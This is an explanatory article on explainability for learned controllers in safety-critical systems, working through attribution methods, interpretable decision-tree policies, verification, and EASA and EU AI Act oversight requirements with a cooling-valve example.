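# Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Control: Feature Attributions, Interpretable Models and Where They Mislead

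## Learned controllers, their operators and two ways to explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of trained models understandable to people. Researchers developed most of its methods for classifiers, models that label an image or score a loan application. Engineers now apply the same methods to learned controllers, which read sensors and set valves, aircraft headings, generator outputs or drug doses where a wrong action can injure someone. A training algorithm produces such a controller by adjusting thousands or millions of numbers until it performs well, so nobody has written down the rule it follows. An engineer who looks at those numbers will not learn what the controller does when a pump fails.

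An explanation should close that gap, but to do so it has to be true of the model and help somebody catch a failure. People often treat these two requirements as one.

### The control loop

In a control loop, sensors measure the plant, which is control engineers' term for the system being controlled, such as a chemical reactor, a power grid or a patient on a ventilator. The controller combines the measurements, sometimes with a short history of earlier ones, into a state. Its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, determines what to do next. Valves or pumps carry out the action, the plant responds, and the sensors measure it again.

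In a classical loop an engineer designs the policy. In reinforcement learning, a common way to obtain a learned one, an algorithm finds the policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each action the algorithm receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. Many such algorithms also learn a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$ it is

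$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A second version, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, gives the same sum when the controller first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. Policy and value function are different objects, and an explanation of one is not an explanation of the other. Knowing why the controller rates a state as bad does not tell an operator why it opened a valve.

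In an invented example, a vessel in a chemical plant has one cooling valve and two sensors, one for temperature and one for pressure. The reward might subtract points for every degree above a safe limit and for every litre of cooling water used. In normal running, the vessel sits at 70 °C and 4 bar, and the policy holds the valve 20% open. At 80 °C and 6 bar, it opens the valve to 70%. If only the temperature rises, it opens the valve to 40%, and if only the pressure rises, to 30%. Temperature alone therefore adds 20 percentage points and pressure alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so anyone explaining the action has to decide which reading gets credit for the other 20.

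The policy's output can go straight to the valve, or it can appear on a screen as advice ("open to 70%") for an operator to accept or refuse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses this difference to classify aviation systems in Issue 02 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). At Level 1, the human user makes every decision and carries out every action, with support from the system. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions itself, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the user watches remotely, or there is no user. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because if an operator has eight seconds to respond and accepts every recommendation, the policy in effect controls the valve.

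Air traffic control is a much larger case. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the British air navigation provider NATS and the University of Exeter, built a digital twin (a simulated copy) of London's area control centre with data from more than 20 million flights. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes how the project used the twin to train a reinforcement learning agent to manage aircraft. The agent's policy is too complex to summarise in a small table like the one of four valve openings.

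### Post-hoc attribution and readable models

One family of methods, called post-hoc, leaves the opaque policy unchanged and computes an explanation after training. The most common form is feature attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per input. In the valve example, the opening rose 50 points above its normal setting, and an attribution might assign 30 of those points to temperature and 20 to pressure. The method compares the actual input with a baseline, which here is the normal readings. Engineers most often meet SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which make the split in different ways.

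The other family of methods produces a policy that a person can read. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. For the valve, a small decision tree would be enough. It could open the valve to 70% if the temperature is above 75 °C and the pressure is above 5 bar, 40% if only the temperature is above its threshold, 30% if only the pressure is, and 20% otherwise. Someone who has read that rule can work out that at 90 °C, if a broken pressure sensor reads zero, the valve opens to 40%, which may not be enough. The scores "30 for temperature, 20 for pressure" don't reveal this failure because they apply only to a different state.

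Readable models also have limits. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that when inputs are correlated, the weights of even a linear model are no longer a good guide to what each input contributes. Temperature and pressure in a closed vessel, for example, are strongly correlated. For a controller the damage is limited, because each weight still shows exactly what the policy does with a reading, but we can't use the weights to infer which reading matters in the process.

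An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, the degree to which it is true of how the model produces its output, or by its plausibility, the degree to which it seems right to a person. For example, a second valve policy might be trained on records in which temperature and pressure always rose together, and end up using pressure alone. An explanation that included temperature would seem right to a chemical engineer but would be false. A faithful explanation would give temperature no weight. It would look wrong to the engineer, but it would be the only warning that the valve will stay nearly shut if the vessel heats up while the pressure sensor is stuck. Mumuni and Mumuni concede that post-hoc explanations may not reflect how a prediction was actually made, and they expect explanations from readable models to be more faithful.

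### Developers, assessors and operators

A developer looking for faults has days to compute thousands of explanations, change an input, rerun the policy and check whether the explanation held up. EASA says her needs include finding the model's boundaries, unwanted bias and regions of poor performance. She needs faithful explanations above all, because she will stop searching too early if an explanation merely looks right. Accident investigators, whom EASA groups with developers, want similar detail, plus recorded data from the flight or shift they are investigating.

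An assessor has to decide before operation whether a system is acceptable in all the conditions it may meet, and a list of scores for one state is weak evidence for that. EASA wants explainability at this stage to support a claim that the system has no unintended behaviours, and that claim also covers untested states. The agency therefore puts "learning assurance" first, meaning planned evidence that the training process has met its requirements, and considers explainability impractical without it. It also admits that this evidence may not make a neural network transparent enough.

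The operator has one recommendation on the screen and minutes or seconds to act. EASA considers an explanation relevant if its receiver can use it to judge whether the decision is appropriate, and this test suits the operator well. However, a long explanation takes attention away from the plant. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no need for, or benefit from, a real-time explanation and would supply it afterwards. Until then, the operator has to rely on training and any warning that the system has left the conditions it was built for. Operators may therefore be unable to read the reasons for bad advice in the seconds when it does the most harm.

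EASA also expects explanations to help build operators' trust, which is a doubtful goal on its own. Trust helps when the system is right but leads to overreliance when it is wrong, and a good explanation should then lower that trust. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) acknowledges that operators may trust outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

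### Rudin's argument and the reply

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, published the best-known critique of explaining opaque models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues in part that if an explanation reproduced exactly what a model computes, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. For example, some explanations use a surrogate, which is a simple model trained to imitate the opaque one. If the surrogate agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time, it misdescribes that model the other 10%.

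For controllers, that figure can make a surrogate look better than it is. A plant runs normally most of the time, so a surrogate of the valve policy could match the policy for 99 hours in every 100 and differ from it only when the vessel overheats.

Rudin also argues on empirical grounds, denying that a readable model generally has to be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful inputs, she argues, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts that predicts reoffending from more than 130 factors. A short list of rules about age, prior offences and sex did about as well on data from Florida. She expects similar results elsewhere because, when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable. She proposes that,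 for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well.

The logical part proves less than it seems to. A surrogate produces its own outputs, so it is wrong wherever they differ from the original's, but an attribution that correctly reports how the valve responds to a small change in temperature is incomplete rather than false. The empirical part is harder to rebut for a system like the cooling valve, which has two physically meaningful readings. However, its evidence comes largely from classification, where each case ends with one prediction, while a controller's errors change the plant and therefore the states the controller encounters next.

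Defenders of opaque models reply that many tasks are unlike the valve. Mumuni and Mumuni observe that individual camera pixels mean little to a person, so even a simple model that uses them is hard to read. They also say that simple models are often less accurate on complex tasks, though competitive on easier ones. A power grid, where effects are delayed and interact, may also need a policy too large for a person to follow. If the opaque controller would prevent accidents that the readable one would not, refusing to use it also leads to injuries. On this view, an explanation can be incomplete as long as it exposes the dangerous errors, and people can then use the better controller.

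Rudin included images in her case for interpretable models, pointing to networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with examples from training. A designer can also limit the opaque part of a controller to perception, using a network to locate the runway and a readable policy to act on that location. EASA reports that some applicants are moving back towards knowledge-based methods because of aviation's safety standards.

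Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much worse a readable controller performs on the task and whether explanations of the opaque one expose its errors, both of which can be measured. If the performance loss is near zero, Rudin's rule applies and the logical argument is unnecessary. If the loss is large and the explanations still miss the errors, approval of the opaque controller has to rest on testing or hard limits on its actions.

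### What the law and aviation guidance ask

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, which means people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. An amending regulation moved the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

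Aviation has its own rules, and EASA has proposed specifications that address the same part of the Act. Issue 02 of its concept paper, the latest final version, contains 19 explainability objectives, which cover clarity, relevance, level of detail, timing, and warnings about unsafe operating conditions. In Objective EXP-17, EASA asks applicants to ensure that each explanation is valid, but it gives no means of compliance for that objective. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems.

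### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions. It can therefore show that a goal is unreachable however much a method is tuned, but it can't show how often the method fails in a real plant. Tests on trained models come closer to measuring that. Researchers give a model a known flaw, or randomize its learned parameters, and check whether the explanation changes as it should. These tests assess whether the explanation is faithful to the model, but they don't involve people.

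Reports from control engineering show whether the methods run on realistic plants and what engineers did with the results. They need careful reading, because checking that the scores match engineering knowledge shows only that the scores are plausible.

Testing whether explanations help people catch a failure requires showing them a system that fails. Experiments that pair wrong advice with an explanation measure overreliance directly, but a novice doing a short screen task is a poor substitute for a shift supervisor. Simulator studies test trained operators with alarms, traffic and time pressure. These studies tend to be small because licensed controllers and plant operators are scarce, and a display that helps in one control room may not help in another.

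## How feature attributions are computed for a controller

In the cooling-valve example, an attribution assigned 30 of the 50 extra points of valve opening to temperature and 20 to pressure. This split came from using the Shapley value as the rule and normal running as the comparison. Another rule or comparison would have produced different numbers, and neither set would be wrong. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's survey is that every attribution method builds in assumptions, and its scores are meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

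A smaller controller makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let $p$ and $t$ be pressure and temperature on a scale where 0 is normal and 1 is high, and let the valve command be

$$f(p,t)=\max(0,\;p+t-1).$$

The valve stays shut until the two readings add up to more than 1. The command is 1 (fully open) in state (1,1) and 0 at the baseline (0,0), which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the two sensors.

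### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The gradient is the cheapest score. It is the slope of the output with respect to each input at the current state,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and software gets all the slopes from one forward and one backward pass through the network. In state (1,1) both slopes are 1. A common variant multiplies each slope by the value of its input, which again gives 1 and 1 here. These add up to 2, twice the command that they are supposed to explain.

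Gradients also understate a feature's importance where the output is flat. Sarpong and Commey use the function $1-e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. A valve command that levels off near fully open has the same shape. If an overheating vessel has driven the valve to that point, the gradient will make temperature look nearly irrelevant.

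Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up slopes along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the state $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, the software places 20 to 300 points on the straight line between baseline and state and computes the output's slope with respect to each input at every point. It then averages each input's slopes and multiplies the average by how far that input moved. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, apart from a small numerical error. For the valve, $p$ and $t$ are equal along the line from (0,0) to (1,1). The command is flat for the first half and rises with slope 1 with respect to each sensor in the second half, so each average slope is 0.5 and each sensor scores 0.5.

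### The Shapley value and LIME

SHAP borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. The inputs are the players. The rule needs a value function $v(S)$, which is the model's output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are "present", and in the simplest version every absent input takes its baseline value. With $d$ inputs in the set $N$, the share of input $i$ is

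$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

The procedure starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It then averages each input's changes over every possible order. In the valve example, switching pressure first leaves the command at 0, and switching temperature then raises it to 1. In the other order, pressure accounts for the whole change, so each sensor averages 0.5.

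The same procedure produced the earlier 30 and 20. Temperature adds 20 points if it goes first and 40 if it goes second, for an average of 30. Pressure adds 10 or 30, for an average of 20. The 20 points that the two readings produce only in combination are split equally between them.

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets zero, and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. These conditions don't specify what "absent" should mean for a pressure sensor.

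Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree in state (1, 1) because the two sensors have identical roles there. With the same controller and baseline, they disagree in state (1, 0.5), where the command is 0.5. The Shapley value assigns 0.25 to each sensor because neither reading alone opens the valve. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.33 to pressure and 0.17 to temperature because pressure changes twice as much as temperature along the straight line from the baseline to the state.

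LIME takes a statistical route and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear with few terms, to the outputs of the opaque one:

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_z \pi_x(z)\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs keep their actual values, and $x_z$ is the input with the rest set to reference values. LIME generates many such lists, runs the model on each $x_z$, and gives more weight $\pi_x(z)$ to the lists closest to the actual state. It then fits $g$ with a penalty $\Omega$ on complexity and uses the coefficients of $g$ as the scores.

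The valve has four input combinations, with output 1 in state (1,1) and 0 in the other three. With equal weights and no penalty, the fit gives each sensor a score of 0.5 but predicts 0.75 in state (1,1). As the weight on (0,0) shrinks towards zero, both scores rise towards 1. The setting that defines "nearby" determines this weight, so changing it can double the scores.

KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, runs the same regression without the penalty. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, chose the regression weights so that the solution gives the exact Shapley values when every combination of inputs is included. With more than about 20 inputs, there are too many combinations to include them all, so KernelSHAP samples some of them and its scores have sampling error.

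### Camera images

A controller that steers from a camera image may have a million pixels as inputs, and nobody wants a million separate scores. Perturbation methods change part of the image and watch the output. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch and records

$$\phi_{\text{patch}}=f(x)-f(x\text{ with the patch covered}),$$

then slides the patch across the image and colours each position by the result. This produces a saliency map, and it works without any access to the inside of the network. For a steering controller, $f$ could be the commanded angle. RISE, a related method, hides random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel the average output over the runs in which it was visible.

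However, the network may treat a grey square on a runway as an obstacle, and the map then shows how the controller reacts to the square rather than how much it relies on what the square covers. Blurring the patch instead of covering it makes this less likely. A generative model can also fill the patch with plausible content, but then someone has to validate that model too.

Occlusion also gives misleading scores to inputs whose effects depend on each other, because it removes only one at a time. If either edge of the runway is enough to steer by, hiding one edge changes nothing, so both edges score zero. For the valve, the scores are too high instead. Resetting either sensor to 0 shuts the valve, so each sensor gets the full score of 1.

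### Changing the baseline

Suppose the pressure had been high all morning and only the temperature has just gone up. The natural baseline is now the state before the change, (1,0), where the valve was also shut. Pressure has the same value in the baseline and the current state, so switching it does nothing. Switching temperature changes the command from 0 to 1, whichever input is switched first. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for pressure and 1 for temperature.

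| Scores in state (1,1), as pressure / temperature | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (uses no baseline) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| LIME, equal weights, no penalty | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 1 |
| Occlusion of one reading | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

Both columns use the same controller and state, so the scores differ only because the baseline changed. Sarpong and Commey work through a nearly identical example and conclude that each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. They consider baseline dependence a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the scores as the only correct answer.

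The pressure score of 0 is correct only as an account of what changed since the morning, but an operator who sees it may stop worrying about the pressure sensor. If that sensor failed and read normal, the command would drop from 1 to 0 and the valve would shut on an overheating vessel.

### Action, prediction or outcome

A classifier has one obvious output to explain, whereas a controller chooses an action, often comes with an estimate of future reward, and then collects some reward. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) argue that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often failed to distinguish these three things. They define a separate game for each, with its own value function, where $C$ is the set of readings that count as known.

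*Behaviour* is the action chosen. For a policy $\pi$ that picks among separate actions, the value function is the average probability of action $a$ over the states that the controller visits and that match the known readings:

$$\tilde\pi^a_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\big].$$

For a continuous command such as a valve opening, the policy's mean command replaces the probability.

*Prediction* is an estimate $\hat v^\pi$ of future reward, which may come from the controller's own value function or from an outside observer. The formula has the same shape:

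$$\hat v^\pi_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big].$$

*Outcome* is the total reward $G_t$ that the controller really obtains on average. Its value function is

$$\tilde v^\pi_s(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G_t\mid S_t=s\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a handicapped copy of the policy. Whenever it visits state $s$, it has to act on the readings in $C$ alone, and everywhere else it acts normally. A reading scores high if losing it in that state would cost reward.

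Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that passes two junctions. A sign at each shows the direction and distance of the destination. Every move costs 1 point and arrival earns 10. At the first junction the sign points right and reads 10 miles, but a left turn would lead to the destination by an equally long route. At the second it points left and reads 2 miles, and a wrong turn there takes the car off the map. Direction and distance happen to get equal scores throughout:

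| What the scores explain | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |
| Outcome: reward obtained | 0 each | 2.5 each |
| Prediction: reward expected | −0.25 each | 0.25 each |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, does not affect the reward, and lowers the forecast because the destination is still far off. The −0.25 does not mean that the sign is hurting performance.

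Their noughts-and-crosses example matters more for safety. An agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the predicted reward is zero from every position. In one position, the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block or lose. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, but the prediction scores are zero for all nine squares because none of them affects the predicted reward.

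The same could happen with a good plant controller. If it keeps the vessel safe from almost every state, its value function will be nearly flat, and an attribution of that function may show nothing even when avoiding an accident depends on one sensor. An engineer who wants to know which sensor failures are dangerous should therefore ask for outcome scores, although these are the hardest to compute.

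### The cost of exact scores

Computing one exact explanation takes on the order of $2^{n}\times|\mathcal{S}|$ steps, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of possible states (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*). The largest example in the 2025 framework paper is Minesweeper on a four-by-four grid, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states. An exact explanation for it takes more than 11 billion steps, and Beechey and colleagues describe the game as close to the limit for exact computation. A plant with 40 sensors has about a trillion combinations of inputs, and the number of steps is that figure multiplied by the number of states. For outcome scores, each pairing of a state with a combination is a separate reinforcement learning problem.

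Beechey and Şimşek replace the exact sums with trained networks. They train one network to predict the policy's output from states with some readings hidden. Its prediction approaches the policy's average output over the possible hidden readings, which is the value function that the Shapley formula needs. They train another network to produce the scores, through a regression much like KernelSHAP's. A final step subtracts the sum of the scores from the required total and adds an equal share of the difference to each score. For outcomes, they train a single value network for every copy of the policy that acts with some readings hidden. After training, computing the scores for a new state takes one pass through a network, and training can continue as the policy changes.

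The method provably recovers exact scores if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. The proof covers only states that the policy visits, and a stuck sensor can put the controller in a state outside that set. The final step makes the scores add up to the right total even when the split between sensors is wrong, so the operator can't use the total to check the learned model's estimates.

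### Correlated sensors

So far we have mostly replaced an absent reading with a fixed baseline value. Most SHAP software instead draws the missing values from a background set of recorded states. The *marginal* version of this method ignores the readings that are present. The *conditional* version, which Beechey and colleagues prefer, draws only from states that match those readings. When sensor readings are correlated, the two versions can give very different scores.

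Take plant records with two conditions, equally common: both readings normal (0,0) or both high (1,1). Suppose one valve policy copies the pressure reading and ignores temperature, and another does the reverse. On these records the two policies behave identically. The Shapley values in state (1,1) are:

| Version (scores as pressure / temperature) | Policy that reads only pressure | Policy that reads only temperature |
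|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| Causal, with temperature driving pressure | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.5 |

The conditional version produces the same attributions for both policies. It assigns importance to a sensor that the controller never reads, because knowing the temperature is as good as knowing the pressure. The marginal version identifies the sensor in use, but it requires running the policy on a hot vessel at normal pressure, which does not occur in the records. Beechey and colleagues object that a policy's response to an invalid state cannot be interpreted. They add that a neural network tends to use every available input a little, so an attribution of exactly zero is rare anyway.

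Specialists disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version for nearly all uses, while Aas and colleagues reject it for risk management because it tests the model on inputs for which no data exist. For a safety case, the marginal version seems the better default. A broken sensor can produce the impossible combinations of readings that the conditional version leaves out, and an assessor needs to know what the valve will do when that happens. The marginal scores should still come with a warning that they depend partly on how the network extrapolates.

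The *causal* version uses knowledge of the process. It sets the present readings by intervention, in the sense of reaching in and fixing them, and lets whatever they drive respond:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big].$$

In the table, heating the vessel raises the pressure, but raising the pressure directly does not heat the vessel. Temperature therefore gets a nonzero attribution through its indirect effect even when the policy uses only pressure, while pressure gets zero when the policy uses only temperature.

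In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation Controlled using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared marginal and causal Shapley values on a real robot. They trained a network in two simulators to move a lever to a target angle with a small robotic arm. The network takes eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and desired angles. It outputs three joint movements and a gripper command. They ran 15 episodes on the physical arm, chose a few moments to explain, and used the episodes that didn't contain those moments as background data.

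For the causal version, the engineers also had to specify which inputs influence which. They put the joint angles before the gripper opening and the distances, and all of these before the lever's current angle. At one moment when the closed gripper was pushing the lever, KernelSHAP gave more credit to the distances, while the causal version gave more to the joint angles. The joint angles and distances share much of the same information, since moving the joints changes the distances. Both methods were applied to the same network and action, so the disagreement came from the methods and the engineers' ordering.

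Remman and colleagues favour the causal scores because the controller moves the joints and because the result agrees better with human intuition. These reasons support the scores' plausibility but don't establish which readings the network relies on. They could have tested that by disturbing the distance readings and the joint angles separately. They acknowledge two defects in the ordering. The software forced them to include the target angle, although nothing in the arm affects the target, and to let the joints drive the gripper opening, which the joints do not necessarily do.

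### Why the scores describe the model and not the plant

Sarpong and Commey collect misreadings of attribution scores from published applied work. One is that raising an input by one unit would change the output by the input's score. In state (1,1), pressure scores 0.5 from the baseline (0,0), but a small rise in pressure increases the formula's output by as much as pressure rises, because the slope there is 1. Another misreading is that a higher-scoring input matters more in the underlying process. The policy that uses only pressure gives temperature a marginal score of zero, but temperature still affects the vessel's risk of rupture.

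This is because every method above, apart from outcome scores, only calls the function $f$ on inputs that the analyst chooses. None of them involves opening the valve, waiting for the cooling water to act and measuring the vessel again. The causal version adds only the engineer's description of how the readings affect each other, which may be wrong. Outcome scores do depend on what happens after the action, but usually in a simulator, and they measure how valuable the information is to one particular policy. To find out whether pressure causes trips, a plant manager needs an experiment or a causal model of the plant.

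### What a report has to state

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that publishes attributions. It is their proposal and no standards body has adopted it, but most of it carries over to controllers directly. A report should state:

- the model and the exact number explained, which for a controller means the action (and which one, if there are several), the predicted value or the outcome;
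- what counts as an input, including any grouping of sensors or pixels, and whether the display shows signed, absolute or clipped scores;
- the baseline, or the background data and the number of samples drawn from it;
- the treatment of absent inputs: fixed, marginal, conditional or causal, with the causal ordering if there is one;
- the path and number of steps for Integrated Gradients, or the sampling scheme, sample size and random seed for SHAP and LIME;
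- which mathematical conditions the scores satisfy under those choices, and which known failures apply, such as correlated sensors.

The remaining items are at least one check that the scores change when the model does, and measurements of the scores' faithfulness and stability. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise first confirming that both explain the same output with the same inputs, then comparing their baselines and value functions, then rerunning each with more computation, and reporting a real disagreement only after these steps. Readers need full disclosure to know what a score of 0.5 refers to, but the limits that impossibility theorems place on these scores still apply.

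For the small valve, the scores are exact Shapley values of the valve command in state (1,1), computed without sampling. The calculation uses pressure and temperature as inputs and replaces absent readings with values from the single baseline (0,0). These details are enough for an engineer on the next shift to recompute both scores, or to use (1,0) as the baseline if the morning's pressure was the better comparison.

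## How interpretable controllers are built and verified

A decision tree gives a controller's rule for every state at once, while attribution scores describe one state at a time, but someone must first produce a tree that controls the plant well. An engineer could write the small tree for the cooling valve by hand. A harder task needs a training algorithm, and the usual ones do not work on trees. They train a network through many tiny changes to its numbers, each of which shifts the output slightly. A tree's choice to test temperature or pressure at its first branch cannot be changed gradually in this way.

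### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, got round this difficulty by training a network first and using it as a teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Train a neural network by reinforcement learning until it performs well, and keep its estimate $Q^*(s,a)$ of the reward to come after each action.
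2. Run a controller in the simulator and record the states it visits. In the first round this controller is the network, and from then on it is the latest tree.
3. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from all of this data, choosing each state with probability proportional to $\tilde\ell(s)=V^*(s)-\min_a Q^*(s,a)$, the reward that the worst possible action would cost there.
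5. Fit a new tree to the training set with a standard tree-learning algorithm, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps the tree that scored best in validation. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds of 10 games each.

Step 2 runs the tree because an imperfect copy drifts into states that the network never visits, and examples from the network's own runs would not show the tree how to recover. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of collecting data while copying trained networks into about 40,000 small policies. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, the policies trained only on the networks' runs did worse.

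Step 4 concentrates the tree's branches on states where mistakes do serious harm. At 70 °C it hardly matters whether the cooling valve is 20% or 25% open, but at 80 °C and 6 bar the wrong opening could destroy the vessel. When a training method produces no $Q^*$, VIPER uses the logarithm of the network's action probabilities instead. The weights then reflect how much more probability the network assigns to its chosen action than to the alternatives, which measures danger less directly.

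Studies disagree on how much the weighting helps. Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes (branches and leaves together) for perfect play in Pong with the weights and 7,967 without them. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that trees of equal size played about equally well with or without the weights. This was not an exact replication, because their trees could compare two inputs in a single test and they capped the number of leaves rather than the depth.

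### Why high fidelity can hide a failure

Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor task to show why simple agreement with the teacher is a poor target. The controller starts in the middle and can earn a reward on either side. The right-hand end gives almost the maximum reward. To get the full maximum, the controller must walk left and step down at exactly the second-to-last cell. If it continues to the left-hand end, it gets nothing. The teacher network walks left and steps down at the correct cell.

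Choosing the policy that agrees most often with the network can mean choosing one that fails. Suppose the corridor has 99 cells on each side of the start and the maximum reward is 300. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on 99 of its 100 moves and earns 0, while one that always goes right agrees on 1 move in 100 and earns more than 299.

Their remedy is to count what each disagreement costs. In a state $s$, a policy $\pi$ gives up

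$$\ell(s,\pi)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi(s)).$$

This loss, averaged over the states the policy visits and multiplied by the number of steps, provably equals the total reward lost compared with the network. The policy that always goes left loses 300, and the other loses less than 1. VIPER has to use the worst action in its weights because it draws the training set before it builds the new tree.

Studies of surrogates still commonly report unweighted agreement, called fidelity:

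$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate, $\pi$ the original policy and $S$ the set of states tested. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, measured both fidelity and reward for surrogates of networks that play two Atari games and land a simulated spacecraft. For one of the landing networks, a decision tree agreed with the network in 78% of states and a logistic regression in 73%. The tree earned 46% of the network's reward and the logistic regression 198%. So the ranking by fidelity was the reverse of the ranking by reward, outside any constructed example.

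Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is right for choosing a controller, but not for explaining the network. A surrogate that earns twice as much as the network is plainly behaving differently, and its reward is no evidence that it describes the network well. Perfect fidelity can also be uninformative. One of their Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action in every state, so every surrogate copied it without error.

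For a plant, the useful figure would be how often the interpretable controller agrees with the network in states where a wrong action would do serious harm, reported separately from normal running. That requires knowing which states those are. If the network underestimates the danger of a stuck sensor, its own $Q^*$ will give that state a low weight, and the state will get little scrutiny in either training or checking.

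### What has been proved about extracted trees

A decision tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each. When the equations of the plant are also simple, software can check all the states together instead of sampling them. Bastani and colleagues ran this check on a toy version of Pong with a single paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other sides. Five numbers describe the state, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in testing.

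They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies after every return, so the paddle never misses. They wrote the tree, the ball's motion and the negation of this claim as linear inequalities, then gave these to Z3, a solver that either finds numbers satisfying all of them or proves that none exist.

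Z3 found failures when the ball started near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one test at the top of the tree to override it. With either this fix or a paddle one unit longer, Z3 proved within five seconds that the controller never loses.

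The original network did not fail from that starting position, so copying had introduced the fault. Ordinary testing missed it, and the proof exposed it. Nobody could run the same check on the original network, so it may or may not have faults of its own.

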